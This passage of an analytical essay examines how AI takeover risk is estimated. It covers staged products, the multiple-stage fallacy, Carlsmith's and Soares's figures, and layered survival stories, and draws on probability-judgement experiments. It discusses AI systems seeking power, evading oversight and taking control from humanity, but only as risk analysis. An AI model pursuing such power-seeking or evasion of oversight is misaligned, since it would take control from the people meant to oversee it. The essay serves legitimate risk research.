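The pull was weaker in a second experiment, in which students saw a hundred marbles from each box in every round. Those who worked from memory estimated an 85% chance as 78%, a pull of one fifth. Those who could see their previous estimates on the screen put it at 83%. Forecasters have no comparable sample of AI takeovers to learn from, so the larger errors in the first experiment are probably the better guide, though a researcher who spends months on a report is in a very different position from a student judging marbles.

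The same random error also affects whole estimates. The next table compares a whole estimate with the product of the estimates for six equally likely stages, assuming a pull of one fifth in both cases.

| True probability of the outcome | Whole estimate | Product of six stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4% |
| 20% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 82% | 48% |

Splitting takeover into stages gives a much more accurate estimate than judging it whole if the true chance is 5%, but a much less accurate one if it is 50% or 90%. Around 20%, the two methods err by similar amounts in opposite directions. Because the more accurate method depends on how high the risk is, it is hard to settle the dispute over method first and then use the result to settle the dispute over risk. The comparison also assumes that people judge a complicated outcome with no more error than a single stage, which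 may overstate the accuracy of whole estimates.

### Multiplying noisy numbers

If the stage probabilities are this unreliable, multiplying them may not be the best way to combine them. People rarely multiply probabilities unprompted. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, showed people a production line with four independent steps, gave them the chance of an error (or of no error) at each step, and asked about the finished product. In all but the simplest cases, people approximated the answer by adding or averaging. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, explain that people take in one number at a time and adjust a running estimate, which makes multiplication difficult because the size of each adjustment depends on the current estimate. For example,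 a second probability of 10% should lower a running estimate of 90% by 81 percentage points, but lower one of 50% by only 45.

Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman argued in 2009 that this habit costs people less than one might expect. As Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, restates the claim, adding or averaging is often as accurate as following probability theory when the inputs are noisy, for instance because they come from small samples. Nilsson and colleagues describe the simulations behind it. The formula for two events is a weighted average that gives more weight to the less likely one:

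estimate = β × lower probability + (1 − β) × higher probability

The simulations applied this formula to noisy probabilities and compared the results with the true probability that both events happen. The correlation was highest at β = 0.8, whatever the amount of noise, and was as strong as the correlation for multiplication. *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* adds that weighted averages like this one come close to the best estimate a Bayesian could make from noisy inputs.

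A correlation, however, only shows that a method ranks events in roughly the right order. It can be high even if every estimate is far too large. For the two boxes with 95% solid marbles, the true chance of drawing a solid one from both is 90%. Multiplying the students' average answers gives 68%, and the weighted average gives 82%, which is closer. For the boxes with 50% and 20% solid marbles, the true chance is 10%, and multiplying comes closer, at 17% compared with 36% for the weighted average. When the students judged such pairs directly, they overestimated the chance by 17 or 18 percentage points on average.

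Takeover estimates need to get the size of the probabilities right, as well as their ranking. The simple average of Carlsmith's five stages up to disempowerment is 58%, and adding a further requirement at 90% would raise it to 63%, although an extra requirement can never make the outcome more likely. The 2009 result is therefore a poor argument for averaging stages, but a better one for modesty about staged estimates, since the correct rule doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer if its inputs are poor.

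### The overconfidence objection

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that people often make the error it describes, and was much more concerned about people who are overconfident because they trust flimsy, oversimplified models. A lot of research supports the general worry about overconfidence. In quizzes, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right only 70% to 80% of the time. On this view, someone who lowers a stage's probability from 90% to 80% is correcting a known bias.

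Erev and his colleagues showed that random error can make the same set of answers look both too cautious and overconfident. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 events with a true chance of 90% and 100 with a true chance of 70%. For the first group she says 90% half the time and 70% half the time. For the second she says 70% half the time, 90% a quarter of the time and 50% a quarter of the time. Her average answer for the likelier events is 80%, so she looks too cautious. But she also looks overconfident, because 25 of the 75 events to which she gave 90% had a true chance of 70%, and only about 83% of those 75 will happen.

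Someone reading a published takeover estimate is in the second position. She sees the stated probabilities, not the true ones, and has to judge how often stages given such probabilities happen. That depends on which stages people list. If nearly all of them are close to certain, most of the middling figures are too low and the reader should raise them. If likely and unlikely stages are mixed, the highest figures tend to be too high. A reader therefore can't conclude from random error alone that a given estimate is too low. Saying that the stages are really near-certain doesn't help, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

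The dispute makes little difference to Carlsmith's number. Undoing a pull of one fifth towards 50% raised his product for the first five stages to 5.8%. If he was overconfident instead, and each figure should move a fifth of the way towards 50%, the product falls to 5.0%. The effect is much larger when the stage probabilities are high. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. Moving his figures a fifth of the way towards 50% would lower the product to 58%.

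How much caution is right also depends on how people respond to the advice. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky had said that people warned about a bias such as overconfidence are bad at telling whether they have corrected too little or too much, and do not reliably correct too little. The commenter cited no study, so this is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to worry that correcting moderate overconfidence could leave people extremely underconfident, particularly in a community that punishes people more for sounding too sure than for sounding too doubtful. Bensinger suspected something similar in his comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main difference in method between himself and Carlsmith, and complained that effective altruists, members of a movement to find the most effective ways to do good,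 had a record of publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low.

It is also odd to treat a very small product as the cautious answer. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% on any of fifty stages ends up more than 99% sure that the outcome won't happen. If she distrusts extreme probabilities, she should distrust that one too. The product could still be right, since fifty uncertain events really are unlikely to all happen, but she can't defend it by appealing to humility.

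### Choosing and merging the stages

A motivated sceptic can lower an estimate by adding stages whose probabilities all look reasonable. For example, they could add to Carlsmith's 5.4% estimate that the AI systems must keep running long enough, must not get in each other's way, must find people willing to help them, must avoid a decisive mistake and must keep what they gain. At 90% each, these five additions bring the total down to 3.2%. But Carlsmith's fifth stage already assumes that humanity has permanently lost power. If that has happened, the systems must have met whichever of these conditions were necessary, so each necessary one has a conditional probability of 100% and the others don't belong in the list. The padding works because 90% sounds like a more cautious estimate than 100%. A reader can test for it by asking how each stage could still fail if all the others had happened.

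A vague last stage for "anything else" that might go wrong can have the same effect. One reader of Kaufman's cryonics estimate thought its main weakness was the size of these leftover probabilities. Kaufman had by then built a second model. In it, he removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed, and he cut most of the probability assigned to "other" because discussion had made him more confident that his list was complete.

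Leaving out near-certain steps can reduce the error, even though it treats them as certain. With a pull of one fifth towards 50%, an estimator would put a step with a true chance of 97% at about 88%, which makes her total roughly 10% too low in relative terms. Leaving the step out makes the total only 3% too high. The two errors are equal at a true chance of about 91%, so leaving out any single step above that level gives a smaller error than including it. However, the small errors add up if she leaves out many steps, and she first has to recognise which ones are near-certain.

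She can also merge stages, but she has to judge each merged stage afresh, as a single event, because multiplying the probabilities she has already stated leaves the total unchanged. In the example with a true total of 50%, merging six stages into three this way raises her estimate from 29% to 40%. But if the six stages each have a true chance of 30%, merging makes her error worse. Each pair has a true chance of 9%, which she states as 17%, and her total rises from 0.15% to 0.5% when the truth is 0.07%. A sceptic can therefore object to merging, as a pessimist does to splitting, because it can make the total less accurate.

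Carlsmith included versions of his argument with fewer premises in an appendix, partly to guard against such problems. Comparing a longer and a shorter version is a useful check on any staged estimate, because consistent judgements would give the same total however the stages were divided. If the totals differ, at least some of the probabilities are wrong. To find out which, the estimator has to go back to each stage and ask whether her reasons for the number are about AI or only about how confident she is willing to sound.

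## Routes to takeover that the stages leave out

Even if an estimator gets every stage right, takeover can be likelier than her product, because it might happen without one of her stages. If T stands for takeover, its probability has two parts:

P(T) = P(T and all the stages happen) + P(T and at least one stage fails)

Multiplying the stages gives only the probability of takeover by the route they describe. The probability of takeover by other routes can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on P(T), as Carlsmith accepts for his own total. The bound holds only if the stage probabilities are right, so the true risk could still be below the 5% he published. If his third premise should be 20% instead of 40%, his product falls to 2.6%, and adding a couple of percentage points for other routes would still leave the total below 5%.

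For each stage before disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument, the table gives his implied probability that it is the first to fail, and a way takeover might happen anyway. The first three examples are his.

| First premise to fail | Probability | How takeover could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 35% | Systems that lack one of the properties he requires, such as advanced planning, seek power anyway |
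| Incentives | 13% | People build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity |
| Alignment difficulty | 31% | Someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, although it did not look attractive to deploy |
| Power-seeking | 7% | Systems gain control without causing $1 trillion of recognisable damage |

Some of these gaps exist because a premise sets a threshold. The third premise is that safe systems are "much harder" to build. If they are only slightly harder, the premise is false, but a careless developer could still build a dangerous system. The last row depends on what counts as damage. Carlsmith notes that a system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and it is unclear whether humanity's loss of control would itself count towards the trillion dollars of damage.

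An estimator can also overlook routes inside a stage. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about "some" deployed systems, so any of them could make it true. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem leads readers to ask whether one particular system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a point where nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, someone who pictured a single developer would say 10%, but the chance that at least one of the ten did so would be 65%.

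### How large the missing part is

The probability of takeover that the stages leave out equals the probability that some stage fails, multiplied by the probability of takeover if one does. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 13.5% chance that the first four premises all hold, and so an 86.5% chance that at least one fails. He allows a percentage point or two for other routes, which implies a chance of takeover of only 1% to 2% in the worlds where at least one of the four fails. In the worlds where all four hold, his chance of catastrophe is 38%. This difference fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

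There is a good argument that the omitted routes add little to the probability of takeover, because takeover mostly implies the premises. If AI systems had taken power from humanity, they would almost certainly be capable and good at planning. Somebody would have built them, probably for a strong reason, and deployed them although they were unsafe. One can imagine exceptions, such as a large group of AI systems that are each safe alone but together take control from humans, but an estimator can reasonably give them little weight.

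Lifland allowed more for what the premises leave out. He put the six premises at 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, and predicted a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The difference of five to ten percentage points is at least as large as Carlsmith's entire estimate. It implies about an 8% to 17% chance of catastrophe in worlds where at least one of the first four premises fails, several times Carlsmith's figure.

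Proportionally, though, the two allowances are almost the same. Carlsmith's raises his product by 20% to 40%, and Lifland's raises his by 17% to 33%. So both men think roughly three quarters or more of the risk comes from scenarios in which all six premises hold. Their products differ by a factor of six, so they disagree much more about the stages than about the routes the stages leave out.

### Catastrophes that are not takeovers

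Part of Lifland's allowance may not concern takeover, since his wider prediction covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule the world permanently, most of humanity would lose power to a human rather than to AI. If terrorists used AI to design a pandemic, everyone might die without any AI system taking control. Adding these cases to a staged estimate would change the event being estimated, because neither is a route to AI takeover. Carlsmith leaves both kinds of case out of his extra percentage point or two, along with catastrophes from misaligned systems that do not seek power.

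*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes the same separation. It models the economic stakes of an AI takeover and treats accidents and deliberate misuse as additional channels, so it concludes that the total risk from AI is greater than its analysis covers. However, its definition of takeover is wider than Carlsmith's and includes people voluntarily handing decisions to AI because it is more efficient or because their competitors are doing so. A voluntary handover becomes a takeover in this report's sense only if people want their power back and cannot get it.

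*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three possible end points: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. These can overlap, since AI systems that took over might also kill everyone. Someone who estimates a 10% chance of takeover and a 10% chance of extinction from AI therefore can't add the two to get the chance of at least one. If every extinction she has in mind comes through a takeover, that chance is 10%, not 20%.

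A later deadline also changes the event being estimated. Carlsmith says his estimates would be higher with a deadline after 2070, but a takeover in 2080 would not show that he had missed a way for one to happen by 2070.

### What people forget when a list is short

An estimator who tries to allow for missing routes has to judge the probability of things she has not listed, and people do this badly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers published in 1978. College students looked at a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

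Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing and were warned in the instructions that the list was probably incomplete. If they had allowed properly for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' whole share to "all other problems".

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share due to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
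| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, 93 students and 13 mechanics. Students with short trees gave "other" only about a third of the share it should have had based on those answers. Mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, gave it about half. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. Students put the battery at 26% with the full tree and at 43% when the tree left out starting, ignition and mischief.

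In that task the answers had to add up to 100, so anyone who forgot one cause had to exaggerate another. A takeover estimate has no fixed total, so forgetting a route lowers it. Slovic and colleagues report a second, more relevant study, in which people who saw a short tree also gave a lower probability of starting failure from all causes combined.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust the experimenters to have listed everything important. They found that people mainly failed to think of the missing causes, though unclear categories also contributed. A note saying that the list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough.

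If Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points covered only a third to a half of what he had left out, it should have been two to six points, for a total of 7% to 11%. That correction is probably too large, because the experimenters deliberately removed major causes, whereas Carlsmith chose premises that he thought captured most of the risk. The experiments also compared people's answers with each other, not with repair-shop records, so they show that people are inconsistent but not that the longer list gave more accurate answers.

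### How naming more routes raises the total

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built these findings into a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support value s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. Her probability for A against an alternative B is

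P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give a possibility more support when its general description is replaced with a list of its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking. Suppose someone's support for "takeover" is 2 and her support for "no takeover" is 8, so her estimate of takeover is 2/10, or 20%. If someone names three routes to takeover and her support for it rises to 3, her estimate becomes 3/11, or 27%. If someone instead lists ways humanity keeps control and her support for "no takeover" rises to 12, her estimate falls to 2/14, or 14%. In either case, she has learned nothing new about AI unless the list includes something she had not considered.

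Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others had a list that named three more diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The two figures should have been equal, because both cover every diagnosis except the first two. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from doctors with the shorter list and 16% from those with the longer one.

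These doctors may have forgotten some diagnoses until they saw them, in which case the longer list was a useful reminder. A second test makes forgetting a less likely explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than ten. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, but the probabilities add up to 164%. All four groups gave higher figures than the published medical research, so in this case naming an outcome made the estimates less accurate.

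People inflated the probability of a named outcome when the alternatives were several unnamed ones, but not when there were only two outcomes, both named. When 149 medical students estimated a patient's chance of either surviving a hospital stay or dying during it, with half answering each question, the two average estimates added up to 99%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, that judgements can also add up to too little, so no standard discount would correct for the effect.

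When people judge the probability of each item on a list separately, evidence that fits every item can push the total further above 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that each of several students was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Only seven people gave the four majors probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science, such as statistics, than when it was French literature or physics, although the four majors covered every possibility in both cases. Similarly, after a striking demonstration of AI capability, someone who judges many takeover routes one at a time might raise her probability for each without checking whether the total leaves enough probability for no takeover.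 Scenario exercises, in which people write out possible futures in detail, can inflate forecasts in a related way.

So estimators will probably give extra routes too little probability if they name none, and may give them too much if they name many. The experiments don't show how many routes an estimator would have to name for the errors to cancel.

### Counting the same world twice

Adding the probabilities of several routes causes a further error if some possible futures contain more than one of them. Suppose an estimator considers takeover through widely sold commercial systems (route A) and takeover through systems that a reckless group has stolen (route B). A route is "open" if it would lead to takeover unless something else did so first. She thinks there is a 25% chance that making AI safe is very hard. If it is, route A has a 40% chance of being open and route B has a 32% chance, independently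 of each other. If it isn't, both are closed.

Considered alone, route A has a probability of 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, and route B has 0.25 × 0.32 = 8%. Both are open with a probability of 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.32 = 3.2%. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 8% − 3.2% = 14.8%

If she adds the routes' probabilities, she gets 18%, about a fifth too high. If she treats the routes as independent, the overlap is only 10% × 8% = 0.8%, and the total is still 17.2%. For the same stand-alone probabilities, a shared cause makes it more likely that several stages all happen but less likely that at least one of several routes is open. Someone who ignores shared causes will therefore underestimate the chance of takeover when she multiplies stages and overestimate it when she combines routes.

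She can avoid the overlap by estimating the probability of route B only in worlds where route A is closed. In those worlds, the chance that AI is very hard to make safe is 16.7% instead of 25%, because route A being closed is some evidence against it. Route B then has a probability of 16.7% × 0.32, or 5.3%, instead of 8%. Route A is closed in 90% of worlds, so route B adds 0.90 × 5.3% = 4.8 percentage points to route A's 10%, for the same total of 14.8%.

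The same check applies to the pathways in Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, which include autonomous misalignment, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They describe them as distinct but interacting. Competition and careless management are among the reasons a company might deploy a misaligned system, and Carlsmith already considered such pressures when he set his stage probabilities. Adding a separate probability for each pathway to his 5% would count many of the same scenarios twice.

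Pulling estimates towards 50% makes the combined probability too low for a long chain of likely stages, but too high for a long list of unlikely routes. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 1%. The chance of at least one is then 9.6%. An estimator who moved every figure a fifth of the way towards 50% would put each route at 10.8% and, after combining them correctly, get a total of 68%. Nate Soares thinks there are many routes to ruin. Even if he is right, a reader who gives each route a modest-sounding probability could end up with a total that is far too high.

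## Estimates built from what survival would require

In 2022, Soares set out his view that most possible futures end in ruin and few in survival. He explained it because people kept assuming he thought only a few futures end in catastrophe, and they couldn't understand why he was so confident that one of them would happen. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within the lifetimes of people alive today, not counting deliberate misuse.

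Carlsmith lists what has to happen for AI systems to take power, while Soares lists what has to go right for humanity to survive, including technical solutions that work, good decisions within the teams building the systems, and global coordination. Both lists are conjunctions, so multiplying the probabilities of their items makes takeover look unlikely in Carlsmith's case and survival look unlikely in Soares's.

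### Two dozen problems

One question in a dialogue on LessWrong is whether such a list commits the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The pessimistic character distinguishes a period when AI systems are weak enough for people to correct from a later one when they are too strong. He supposes that two dozen things change between the two periods, and argues that even if people foresee and prepare for three quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try, and they will have no solutions for the changes they did not foresee.

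The optimistic character replies with a calculation. Suppose the true chance that everything goes well is 90%, and somebody splits it into 24 parts. An estimator who gives each part 95%, which sounds confident, gets

0.95²⁴ = 0.29

She would have to assign each part a probability of 99.6% to get the true figure of 90%, and few people would be willing to go that high. The pessimist calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it.

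The optimist points out that someone could once have argued in the same way that no program would ever make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn to draw hands and birds and to choose pleasing colours and compositions. Programs learned to do all of these. Those problems were not independent, and the 24 changes aren't independent either if a single fact, such as how well training carries over to new situations, decides most of them.

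One reader of the dialogue made the good point, on the pessimist's behalf, that image generators did not succeed on the first try. The early ones produced crazy pictures, and their developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. The pessimist is worried about a step that nobody can repeat. This justifies giving each problem a lower probability of being solved, but not treating the 24 problems as independent.

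Another reader pointed out that past success can be a bad sign. If a team fixes three problems in a row after they occur, it has shown that it can repair things but also that it doesn't see problems coming, so an observer should become less confident that it will prevent a fourth. A team that had prevented all three would deserve more confidence. An estimator who works through a list of requirements therefore has to imagine how people met the earlier ones, not just that they did.

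### Soares's answer

Soares expected the objection, since he had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He also admits that meeting one requirement could remove the need for another, since a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary. But he thinks the requirements are correlated mainly because they depend on humanity's competence, which he rates very low. If humanity turned out to be much more competent than it looks, it would probably meet many of them together. Adding more requirements therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence.

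To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent enough to solve every problem it faces, and that otherwise it has a 50% chance of solving each one. The probability of solving any one problem, considered on its own, is then 52.5%.

| Number of problems | Product of the stand-alone probabilities | Correct chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
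| 3 | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The product approaches zero as the list grows, but the correct figure levels off at 5%. So Soares can hold that ruin is more than 90% likely without multiplying the probabilities incorrectly. This is the best defence available to him, but it makes his estimate depend almost entirely on the 5%, since the length of the list hardly matters beyond the first half-dozen problems. Someone who gave competence a 15% probability instead would put ruin at 84% with six problems.

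Soares cites the American response to Covid as evidence of incompetence. By his account, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use it. He also thinks most work on aligning AI doesn't try to address the problems he considers lethal. But the same government helped pay for vaccines that reached the public within a year, so competence may vary a lot between tasks. The difficulty of making AI safe could also be a shared cause. If it turns out to be easy, an incompetent humanity might survive anyway. Soares leaves some room for this, since one of his reasons for hope is that his whole model could be wrong.

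One commenter complained that his list assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI had an 80% chance of winning, the 93.5% chance of ruin with six problems would fall to 75%. A list of requirements for survival overstates the danger whenever humanity could fail to meet one of them and still survive.

### Four survival stories

Ruin can also be the outcome that requires many things to happen. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI and treats them as layers of protection. Humanity survives if any layer holds, so ruin requires all four to fail.

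| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI keeps improving, and millions of systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | Each developer gains by carrying on, and the ban has to last |
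| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that destroying humanity would not serve | Such systems would compete with people for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that means to destroy them | Every safety method sometimes fails, and small risks add up |

They look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. These outcomes only partly overlap with takeover. If AI systems held political power but let people live freely, that would be a takeover, yet humanity would have survived in their sense. They also count destruction by terrorists who use AI, which is not a takeover.

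The chain rule then gives the probability of doom:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either sort) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first head. Humanity survives unless all four land tails. They then invent several characters with different views. Each percentage under the four stories is the chance that the story comes true if the earlier ones do not.

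| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A sixth character gives each story between 5% and 25%, which puts the probability of doom between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.) The characters' estimates differ so widely because their disagreements about each layer multiply. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so her probability of doom is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

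Cappelen and colleagues firmly conclude only that doom has a significant probability, of at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will succeed, if needed, to keep the probability of doom below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong attitude to be forced into, given the difficulties each story faces. The argument does rule out complacency, but it is easier to get below 5% than they suggest. Someone who gave each of the four stories a 53% chance would arrive at 4.9% without holding a strong attitude about any of them. Their case depends on readers accepting that most of the stories have less than a 50% chance.

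The moderate optimist's numbers can also understate the risk. Imagine a reader who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist are equally likely to be right. For any one layer by itself, she would estimate a 50% chance of failure, halfway between 10% and 90%, and multiplying four such estimates gives 6.25%. But her actual probability of doom is the average of the two characters' totals, 65.6% and 0.01%, which is 33%, about five times as high. The product is too low because she hasn't updated after each failure. Once the technical plateau has failed, the pessimist is 90% likely to be right, so she should put the chance that the ban fails too at 82% rather than 50%.

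### Small risks over a long time

In the fourth layer, Cappelen and colleagues' argument changes direction and resembles Soares's. Survival through oversight requires oversight to work repeatedly for thousands of years, which is itself a long conjunction. If the yearly risk is one in a thousand, the chance of destruction within three thousand years is 95%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a yearly risk below about one in 58,000.

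Harms's example of a 1% yearly risk that compounds to 63% is a warning against this sort of calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that a method of oversight is completely sound, and that otherwise it carries a 1% risk each year. The risk in the first year is 0.5%. Compounding that figure over a thousand years gives a 0.7% chance of survival, but the right answer is 50%, because a sound method stays sound. Each year without a failure is evidence that the method is sound.

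Cappelen and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that small risks accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated, and they expect new risks to keep arising because developers will go on making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems remain safe. From time to time, they argue, a new ability will appear that existing safety methods can't handle. A good record with last century's systems would then be weaker evidence that this century's are safe. How pessimistic to be about oversight therefore depends largely on whether AI keeps becoming more powerful for as long as they assume.

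### Survival stories that nobody listed

Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because takeover could happen without one of his stages. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who replied to the paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, points out that the product from a list of survival stories is instead an upper bound on the probability of doom, because humanity could survive in a way that is missing from the list.

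His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them perhaps misaligned, in which the others would stop any system that tried to take control. This world is not a case of either plateau, because the systems are extremely powerful, or of alignment, because most of them may be misaligned. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such cases as oversight, but in Dung's version humans don't oversee some of the systems at all. He draws a comparison with humans, who have not destroyed humanity so far because no individual has the means and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

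Adding a fifth story called "anything else" makes the list logically complete, but Dung argues that this doesn't help, because an estimator can't judge the probability of scenarios she has never thought of. She can also overlook possibilities within a story. If she sets her figure for oversight without considering that rival AI systems might restrain each other, the figure will be too low even if the definition of oversight covers that case.

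He recommends listing both routes to doom and routes to survival, so that the truth lies between the two totals. If the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This test is useful only when one person judges the same event both ways. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% can't be used as bounds on the risk, because they concern different outcomes and periods and reflect different opinions about AI.

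In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party. Illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of what could keep him away, and it would be strange if he stayed at home for some other reason.

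Adding a story that has a 20% chance of saving humanity when all the others fail would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 5%, so omitting one moderately likely story makes little difference. But the party analogy is too comforting, because people have learned why guests stay away by going to many parties, and nobody has watched a civilisation survive superintelligent AI. Even experience may not be enough, since the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments also underestimated the causes missing from their list.

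The benefit of the fifth story is also uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues start from a simple model in which several AI systems divide the world's resources by bargaining. If half the systems are aligned, humanity gets about half the resources, whereas with a single system it would face an even chance of getting everything or being destroyed. A cautious person would prefer the certain half. Cappelen and colleagues add that the model may be too hopeful. The systems might fight rather than bargain, it might be easy for the misaligned ones to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and safety features might leave the aligned systems weaker than their rivals.

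The upper bound also requires that each layer be enough to save humanity if it holds. Kate Vredenburgh, another of the critics in the journal, doubts that each one would be. She compares some risks from AI to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank sets off. Banks grow more dependent on each other over many years, which makes them more fragile, until some event brings them down together. If AI weakened political, economic and military systems in this way, humanity might reach a technical plateau and still face disaster from the AI systems it already had. The product would then be too low.

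Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definition already covers this case. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they were powerful enough to destroy it, so there was no technical plateau. This reply preserves the upper bound, but it means that a plateau requires more than a halt in AI progress. Someone who gave the plateau story 50% because she pictured only a halt should now lower her figure.

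### Layers that fail together

In *What are the odds* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi objects to the P(doom) an undecided person would get by assigning 50% to each layer. He grants that the formula is correct but argues that 50% for each layer is the wrong way to express ignorance when the layers are connected.

Consider alignment and oversight. People will probably rely on AI systems to watch over other AI systems, and that works only if the watchers are aligned. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and supposes that an ignorant person thinks the two equally likely to be what makes oversight work. If alignment has failed, the first group of methods is gone, and the chance that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25%. The chance of doom rises by half:

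0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

He then adds a third group, methods of oversight that amount to banning the research. By the time oversight is needed, the ban has also failed, so only one of the three groups remains. Oversight now has a one-in-six chance of working, and the estimated probability of doom is 10.4%.

This is a failure to update on earlier stages, where each stage is the failure of a protection. The moderate optimist may still be right, because her 50% for oversight is meant to be the chance that it succeeds after alignment has already failed. But someone could easily write down 50% while thinking about oversight in general.

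Grossi also describes how one failed layer can damage the next. Suppose an alarming accident leads to a ban on AI research, and safety work loses its funding too. If a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, humans will understand it less well than if they had kept working, and their methods of control will be out of date. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents slowed the development of safer reactors and left old ones running. An estimator who considers oversight after "no ban" should therefore distinguish a world where nobody tried a ban from one where a ban failed.

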